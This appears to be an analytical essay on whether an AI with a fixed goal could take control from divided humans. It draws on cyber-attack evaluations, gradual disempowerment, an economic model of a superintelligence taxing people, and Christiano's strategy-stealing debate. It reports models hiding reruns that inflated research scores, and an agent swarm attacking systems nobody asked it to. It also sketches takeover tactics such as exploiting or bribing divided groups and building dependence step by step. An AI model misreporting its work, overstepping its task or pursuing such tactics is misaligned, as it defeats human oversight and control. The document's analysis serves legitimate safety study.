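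Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the institute spent five months designing, building and securing it, working with the security firm SpecterOps. The institute had left a weak path in its earlier networks for models to find, but not in this one. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so on all 11 of its finished runs. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired tools when existing ones didn't work, which the institute had not seen in its test networks before.

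These results weaken the hope that an unfamiliar network would stop an AI. But the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching.

The simulation's lack of a security team matters most here, because experimenting involves failed attempts, and in a defended network these can reveal the intruder. Suppose a model fails 20 times before it finds a way in. If each failure has a 10% chance of alerting somebody, the model has only about a 12% chance of getting in unnoticed. If each has a 1% chance, it has about an 82% chance. The simulation measured how well the models could break in when failures had no consequences, but a real attack would also depend on how well they could avoid detection.

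There is some evidence about hiding, though only for the older of the two models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, found that the model averaged 100% both on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion it scored 52%, against 51% for Sol. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Evasion hardly improved in this generation of models, but it may in the next, since nothing suggests that it is impossible to learn.

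People can't reverse a takeover, by definition, so in a sense they get only one chance too. If many AI systems could each make an attempt, the failure of one wouldn't end the danger. Thirty independent attempts, each with a 3% chance of success, would have about a 60% chance of producing at least one success. But real attempts wouldn't be independent, because an obvious failure would probably lead people to restrict other systems. The chance of success should therefore fall after the first few attempts, as long as people noticed them and agreed on what to do.

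### Opponents with many values

A security team that finds an AI intruder can cut connections, replace passwords and look for the same intruder elsewhere. The AI then faces a different network from the one it studied. It can adapt too, perhaps faster than people can, so people aren't guaranteed to win. But because they can respond, the AI can't settle its whole plan in advance, the way Hayek's engineer could with a bridge.

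Disagreement about values still matters to an AI seeking control. The AI can ignore people's values when it ranks outcomes, but it has to account for them when it predicts what people will do, because people act on what they value.

People's differing values can make it harder for an AI to take control. If an AI diverted electricity to its own computers, hospital managers would worry about their patients, farmers about their refrigerated milk, and civil libertarians about who had given the order. Like Lindblom's watchdogs, each group could notice a threat to something it cared about without understanding the AI's plan, and they could all support shutting the AI down without agreeing with one another.

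But division also makes people easier to defeat. Suppose a city wants to replace an AI that runs its buses, traffic lights and electricity. The commuters, the households and the bus supporters each favour a different replacement, and each group would rather keep the AI than accept another group's choice. No replacement can win a majority, so the AI stays, even though every group would like to be rid of it. Hayek described a parliament that had the same problem choosing an economic plan. An AI that understood the city's politics could encourage the quarrel or offer one group better service in return for its support.

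Whether division helps people or hurts them depends a great deal on how many of them have to act together. Imagine five groups, and suppose the AI has an 80% chance of deceiving, bribing or disabling any one of them. If each group can shut the AI down alone, it has to neutralise all five, and its chance of doing so is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If all five have to agree before anyone can shut it down, neutralising one is enough, and it has a better than 99.9% chance. (Both figures assume that success with one group doesn't affect the others.)

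People who disagree about what they want can still be good at resisting an AI if many of them can each stop it on their own. They are much weaker if they first have to agree on a common plan. But if any group can switch the AI off, somebody may shut down a useful system out of spite or by mistake.

### A clear goal and no way to reach it

An AI may also fail because it can't work out how to do something, even if nobody is trying to stop it. Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a new technique for training AI models after their initial training. The goal was about as clear as a research goal can be, since the technique had to score better than a strong existing one. The researchers also knew that a good answer existed, because people had recently published one that the models had never seen. In that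 technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised processors. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's improvement, but its method made training much slower. After adjusting for that and excluding what was out of scope, the researchers credited it with 15%. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. Two newer models apparently remembered the published technique from their training data but still failed to match it, so having the right idea wasn't enough to reproduce the result.

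Both of the original models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that one would score well by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up didn't mention its own reruns at all. An AI that delegated research to other AI systems might receive reports like these, and so have some of the trouble Mao had with his officials. A clear numerical goal doesn't prevent such misreporting, and may have encouraged these models to fish for better scores.

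The test covered only one piece of research, and Epoch AI expects later models to do better, with good reason. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities of public models were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Earlier that month, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold in July, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low.

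Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed misalignment in a separate METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models had been low in July. They thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training meant to align them. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to block publication but made no redactions.

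Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also begins its case with ability, claiming that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists as a limitation that capabilities could change suddenly as models grow, so this kind of reassurance could stop holding within a few model releases. It also doesn't depend on contested values, since a model that can't carry out a long secret plan will fail at it even if everyone agrees about values.

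### Taking control in small steps

Most of the limits so far are strongest for an AI that relies on a single large move. An AI could avoid some of them by using Lindblom's branch method, which proceeds by small steps. Each step needs only a short-range forecast, sets the AI back only a little if it fails, and lets the AI learn something about how people respond before it takes the next one. Opponents may also have less reason to react to a small step. A long secret campaign gives people more time to discover it, but small steps don't have to be secret if each one looks useful.

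Suppose an electricity company lets an AI predict demand, then schedule repairs the next year and operate the switches the year after. In the fourth year, the company stops training engineers to run the grid by hand. Each change saves money and passes its own safety review. Going back would have taken a week after the first change but might take two years after the fourth. The watchdogs have had four chances to object, but nobody has asked them whether the company should become unable to manage without the AI.

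The AI in this example doesn't need to want control at all. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose power through a long series of such changes, without any sudden jump in AI abilities or coordinated attempt to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Large social systems such as economies and governments now serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will.
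2. People keep these systems in line directly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and indirectly, because the systems can't run without human work.
3. If AI does more of the work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something bad for people, AI may pursue that reward more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others, as when companies use their profits to influence the law.
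6. If the systems drift far enough together, people will no longer be able to command resources or affect what happens.

People also have indirect influence through their work and spending, which is easy to overlook. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70%. A shop caters to a nurse because she has money to spend, which she earns because a hospital needs her work. If AI did her job and most other jobs, businesses would have less reason to care what she wanted. A government that raised its taxes from AI companies would likewise depend less on keeping its citizens productive, and so have less incentive to ensure they had a say.

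Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay comfortable, perhaps on government payments, while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In the worse one, they can't afford basic necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Hayek's price system would do nothing to prevent the second outcome. If households can pay 30 pence for a unit of electricity and a data centre can pay 50, the electricity will go to the data centre, and neither side needs to know why it has become scarce. The system is then working as Hayek described. It uses scattered knowledge to serve whoever has money to spend, and so far those buyers have mostly been people.

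One objection is that people would see this coming and stop it while they still had votes, property and armies. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those who held back would be at a competitive disadvantage. A company that insisted on close human supervision would lose business to one that didn't, and the winners could spend some of their profits on persuading governments and the public. This is plausible for a single company or a small country, but less so for a large group of countries that took the danger seriously. Such a group could, for instance, tax AI companies and share out the money. Much depends on whether people notice in time, and the milder outcome is hard to notice because incomes may be rising throughout.

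Contested values make this harder, because people who disagree about what an economy is for will also disagree about how much influence they can safely lose and which uses of AI to give up first. Incrementalism normally relies on people noticing harm and correcting it later, so it offers little protection when each step also reduces their ability to correct it.

### A superintelligence with a reason to hold back

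An AI that had overcome all these limits might still choose to leave people something. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson models an AI that is far more capable than people, wants resources, and gives human welfare no weight. Its goal is to make paperclips, and people own the zinc it needs. Thompson considers four situations, and in the last three he assumes that people are too weak to punish the AI.

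| Situation | What the AI does | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| People can punish theft | Buys the zinc | Punishing a theft has to cost people less than putting up with it |
| Rival AI systems control other areas | Takes some of the zinc | People can move production to a rival, and the AI is patient |
| One AI rules and nobody can leave | Taxes people | The AI is patient |
| The AI gets only one chance to take | Pays in advance | The AI is fairly patient; otherwise it ignores people |

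The third situation shows how the model works. If the AI takes everything now, it gets a large amount S, but people then have little reason to produce, so it gets only a small amount s in each later period. If it taxes them, it gets a middling amount T in every period. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures the AI's patience. With a δ of 0.9, for example, a unit of zinc next period is worth 0.9 units now. Taxing is at least as good as taking everything if

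T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose an AI gets 100 units now and 20 in each later period if it takes everything, or 40 in every period if it taxes people. It will tax them if its discount factor, δ, is at least 60/80, or 0.75. With a δ of 0.9, taxing is worth 400 units in total and taking everything 280. With a δ of 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and taking everything 120.

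In the last situation, the AI won't be back, so it can't benefit from a future tax. But people know that it will take any surplus, so they produce only enough to live on. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, so if it is patient enough, it pays people beforehand to mine more. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI and have nowhere else to go, and the AI is impatient.

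Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can make backups and has no natural lifespan. But an AI that expects it might be stopped has reason to hurry. If it has a 30% chance of being shut down in each period, its δ is effectively 0.7, even if it cares equally about every period it lives to see. With the numbers above, it would take everything. Resistance too weak to remove the AI could therefore make it more destructive, unless people could promise to leave it alone as long as it only taxed them.

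The model also assumes that people are worth keeping. Thompson defends this by appealing to comparative advantage. Even an AI that was better than people at everything might leave the mining to them, because its time would be more valuable elsewhere. This argument holds only if the AI can't get more by replacing them. If it could seize the mines, install machines and get 60 units a period, it would prefer that to a tax of 40, however patient it was. The land and energy that keep a miner alive might also be worth more to the AI than the zinc the miner produces. Thompson discusses an AI that needs nothing from people and suggests that they might pay it to do less harm, but it is hard to see what they could offer it.

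The model also treats people as a single player, which hides the difficulty divided opponents have in acting together. Suppose people lose 10 units in total from a theft and would lose 6 by punishing it. A single player would punish it. But if 9 of the 10 units are lost by one mining region, and the rest of the country would bear the loss from punishing the theft, the rest of the country may decide to accept losing 1 unit instead. The model also limits the AI's options. In the last situation, for instance, the AI can trade with people, steal from them or ignore them, but it can't threaten them into working, although an agent strong enough to take everything could presumably do that too.

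Even if Thompson is right, the model mostly describes how an AI would treat people after they had lost control. The AI that taxes them is what Thompson calls a "rational autocrat", and the same reasoning applies to an AI that enslaves people and keeps them healthy because healthy slaves produce more.

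## Whether one fixed goal has an advantage over many contested ones

Before an AI could impose Thompson's tax, it would have to win a contest against people who start with nearly all the money, land, computers and weapons. Having one fixed goal while those people want many different things doesn't by itself give the AI an advantage.

In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, if a misaligned AI has some way of gaining influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could do something equivalent and gain about as much influence. Their influence would be flexible, meaning that they could decide later what to use it for. For example, if an AI trades shares to pay for paperclip factories, people can have their own AI trade shares in the same way and keep the profits in the bank until they know what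 they want.

If the assumption is true, contested values are much less of a handicap than they seem. The commuters, the households and the bus supporters can't agree on a road, but each group can save money without settling that argument first.

The name comes from a proof in game theory that the second player in games like noughts and crosses can't have a guaranteed win. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move, which never does harm in such games, and then use the same strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible. The proof requires only that a strategy open to one side is open to the other, not that anyone watches an opponent and copies the moves.

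### Ninety-nine groups against one

Christiano considered a world in which a misaligned AI controls 1% of the resources and people control 99%. He hoped that people would end up with at least 99% of the influence, and he relied on a proof in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In Taylor's games, the players divide a fixed total. Each player chooses an action, and each player's share depends on everyone's actions and perhaps on some unknown fact about the world. The games are symmetric, meaning that the players' identities don't affect their shares.

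Suppose one AI and 99 people play a game of this kind. The people find out how the AI chooses its action, including any use of chance, and each of them separately chooses in the same way. Nothing then distinguishes the AI from the other players, so each player's expected share is 1%, and the people's shares add up to 99%, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. If the AI's side has several players, the people divide into groups of that size and each group copies the AI's side.

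These 99 groups don't have to cooperate with one another, and each could have a different idea of a good society. But the members of each group have to work together as well as the AI's side does.

A majority that doesn't divide evenly can do worse than its size suggests. In one game, five players with a dollar each choose red or blue. Everyone in the larger group hands over their dollar, and the smaller group shares the money. If all five choose the same colour, nobody pays. Suppose two players agree to choose different colours. The best the other three can do is split two and one, which leaves them with $2.50 between them, so 60% of the players have half the money. With 99 players against one there is no remainder, so this problem doesn't arise.

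In other games a united majority can take nearly everything. In one such game, each of 100 players picks a number from 1 to 100, and those who pick the most popular number share the total. If 51 players secretly agree on a random number, each outsider has a 1% chance of guessing it, so the outsiders together can expect less than 1% of the total. But *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* points out that a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, and a number known to 51 players may not stay secret.

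Taylor also noted that copying a strategy can be difficult because the best way to gain resources depends on one's situation. An AI that schedules ships for a port might gain influence by favouring some shipping lines over others. A farmers' union that understood this strategy would still have to find an equivalent for farming, and the proof doesn't show how. The players in Taylor's games also move simultaneously, whereas a real AI might move first and in secret. If it disabled everyone who could oppose it, learning its strategy afterwards wouldn't help them.

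### Advantages that depend on what the AI wants

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thought the most important was that people might learn to build very intelligent AI systems but not aligned ones. Building an intelligent AI would then be a good strategy only for someone who shared the AI's goals. Several of the other failures depend on what the two sides value.

People are fragile in ways that a paperclip maximiser isn't, so it could make threats that they couldn't make in return, such as releasing an engineered plague. An AI that served people would share their weakness, partly because it would need living people to tell it what they wanted. Christiano added that the asymmetry might run the other way, since machines depend on complicated infrastructure. An AI that needs power stations and chip factories would be vulnerable to attacks on them.

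A minority can also use threats in bargaining. In Christiano's example, 99% of agents hold one set of values, 1% hold another, and the 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The majority can't usefully make the same threat, because carrying it out would lose them 99% of the world. If the majority cares only about its expected share, it should refuse as long as the chance that the minority would carry out the threat is below about 49%, since a 51% chance of keeping 99% is slightly better than a guaranteed half. Christiano had no strong view about how serious this problem was. A paperclip maximiser would get no paperclips from a destroyed world, so people might reasonably doubt its threat.

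Having little to lose can make an agent reckless. For example, a technology might have a 20% chance of destroying everything and an 80% chance of raising an AI's share of resources from 1% to 10%. Using it would raise the AI's expected share from 1% to 8% but cut people's expected share from 99% to 72%. Christiano didn't think recklessness was a major concern, because causing extinction on purpose seems much easier than causing it by accident.

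These three advantages come from what the AI's goal is, not from its having only one. An AI whose only goal was keeping one village healthy would be as easy to threaten with a plague as the villagers are. The AI that couldn't rank paperclips against stamps could threaten a plague as effectively as any maximiser.

The number of values people hold matters more for persuasion. It may be easier to convert people to a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to a subtle mixture of values. Christiano credited this worry to Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment. People who hold the mixture can't copy the strategy, because their values are harder to spread. An AI that does whatever its user wants is also vulnerable, because a rival can redirect it by changing the user's mind. People could protect themselves by talking to hardly anyone, but Christiano thought they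 might not accept that.

An explicit goal may also make cooperation easier. If one AI wants paperclips and another wants stamps, they could agree to count two stamps as one paperclip and pursue the total together. People who can't state their values so exactly need courts, parliaments and shareholders' meetings to manage what they own jointly. Christiano, who credited this point to Dai as well, thought these arrangements work well enough to keep the disadvantage small. If he was wrong, contested values would weaken people directly and undermine Taylor's argument, which needs each of the 99 groups to act as effectively as the AI's side.

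Finally, people want things now. Christiano supposed that an AI with 1% of the world's resources spends all of them on influencing the future, while people spend a tenth of theirs. The AI then spends 1 unit to people's 9.9 and gets about 9% of the influence. If people spent only a hundredth, the AI would get just over half. This doesn't depend on disagreement, since a population that agreed about everything and wanted to live well this year would lose influence in the same way.

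Christiano considered this a one-time advantage, which the majority might partly recover by taxing savers. Dai found that too glib, because people might decide on reflection that they should have cared much more about the long term, and by then they could have lost much of the future's potential value. Christiano replied that he did worry about people neglecting the long term, and about AI giving them new ways to get it wrong.

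### Gathering influence for people who haven't decided

Dai's larger objection was that the AI systems competing on people's behalf would be at a disadvantage if they were corrigible, as Christiano wanted, meaning roughly that they would keep their users informed and in control. A misaligned AI plans directly for its final goal, but a corrigible one has to respect what its users want in the near future, and users make mistakes. They may not realise that some resource will be valuable in thirty years. Dai compared the users to someone playing chess against a superhuman program. The player may see that the program is taking better squares, but can only match it by handing every move to another program that plays to win.

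Christiano answered that he was imagining users who ask for money and continued control over it, or simply for influence they could use later, rather than users who give narrow orders such as to start a car company. An AI given such a broad request wouldn't have to observe its rival's plan, because it could search for plans by whatever method the rival had used. Even if it understood nothing about its user, it could still look for a plan useful for many different goals.

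Dai doubted that the method would carry over, because the misaligned AI is looking for the best way to reach one particular goal, rather than for influence in general, and its rival has no such goal to plan for. They didn't resolve this.

The advantage of a fixed goal probably depends on the resource. Money, computers and electricity are useful for almost any purpose, so an AI gathering them for undecided people might do nearly as well as one whose goal is to make paperclips. But the paperclip maximiser can also turn a forest into an iron mine today, while an AI that is keeping its users' options open has to leave the forest alone in case they turn out to want it. This limit is value-based, because it exists only when people don't yet know, or don't agree on, what they want.

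Christiano concluded that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to serve as a starting point. Other readers have rejected it because of the same list of failures. It looks too optimistic as a claim that the two sides would be evenly matched, especially if the AI can strike first.

### Stopping a minority without copying it

Christiano ended with a better reason for hope, which is that a large majority can stop a minority from doing something bad. If an AI threatens people with a plague, they don't need to threaten one back as long as they can find its computers and switch them off. This doesn't depend on the two sides having similar values, but people do have to want the same thing for long enough to act.

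They can want it without agreeing about much else. If we add an AI takeover to the freeway plans as a fourth option, the three groups will probably all rank it last. Majority preferences would still cycle among Direct, Outer and Spur, but everyone would prefer each of those plans to takeover, so Arrow's weak Pareto condition would require society to prefer them too. Whether an AI should take over the city would therefore have a right answer, even though what the city should build may not. People would share a single end on that question, as Hayek's general has a single end.

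People might not all oppose an AI takeover. A group that hated its rivals might prefer an AI's rule to theirs, and Dai noted that some people would like to end all life to end suffering. A more common difficulty is that people usually choose whether to give something up for a measure that might make a takeover less likely, rather than choosing directly between takeover and no takeover.

Two people with the same values can vote differently on delaying AI development because they disagree about how likely a takeover is. Suppose both count a takeover as a loss of 100 and a year's delay as a loss of 2, and both believe the delay would halve the risk. If one thinks the risk is 20%, the delay reduces the expected loss from a takeover by 10, so that person votes for it. If the other thinks the risk is 1%, the delay reduces that loss by only 0.5, which is less than the 2 lost by delaying, so the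 other person votes against it.

### The dispute over pacing AI in 2026

Governments and AI companies faced a choice like this in 2026. In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking the US government for tools to slow AI development if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of agents in an incident at OpenAI had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The four biggest laboratories rarely agree on anything, but they all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

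The aim of keeping AI under human control kept its support when stated that generally. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable AI should become relative to people. The same day, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a British call for a global pact to keep AI under human control, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) recount in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. So competitors with a lot of money at stake could name an outcome they all wanted to avoid.

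They and their critics disagreed about how to avoid it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five elements, including outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help improve later ones. But he rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supported much of this but still wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek a deal with China. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the proposed wait would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months. Amodei had suggested in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Lifland thought that making the risk very small would take many years.

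In this part of the dispute, as in NASA's argument about how to reach the moon, the two sides want much the same result and disagree about what would produce it. Evidence could change their minds, but it will be harder to get than it was for NASA, because nobody can calculate how long it takes to learn to align a superintelligent AI the way engineers calculate weights and fuel. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

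The dispute about costs is more like the one over the freeway. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of complying with such a law and small firms with many specialised models can't. Sacks didn't object to companies slowing down by themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he wanted product liability to discipline them instead of a system of approvals. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too. Whether they are is a question of fact, but how many small firms a given reduction in risk is worth is a question of values.

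People also disagreed about who should decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that the commercial race was harmful but objected to letting the industry police itself, and observed that Anthropic was winning that race. China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Such suspicion is hard to remove with a better plan, because a slowdown tends to keep competitors in their current order. Those behind therefore have reason to distrust a slowdown proposed by the leader, even if they fear a takeover as much as the leader does.

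Six companies signed a one-page voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but it had produced little by December. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as sufficient. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

This is some evidence against relying on a shared goal, but it isn't a direct test, because people were responding to a forecast. They might unite much faster against an AI that had visibly attacked them, as Americans did after Pearl Harbor. Switching off one rogue system also requires agreement from fewer people than slowing a whole industry. But a capable AI would have good reason to avoid a visible attack until resistance was useless, so people may have to do most of their cooperating while the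 danger is still only predicted.

Until they do, a company can slow down alone, but this may not achieve much. Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Lifland estimated that this would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two or three days, perhaps slightly more.
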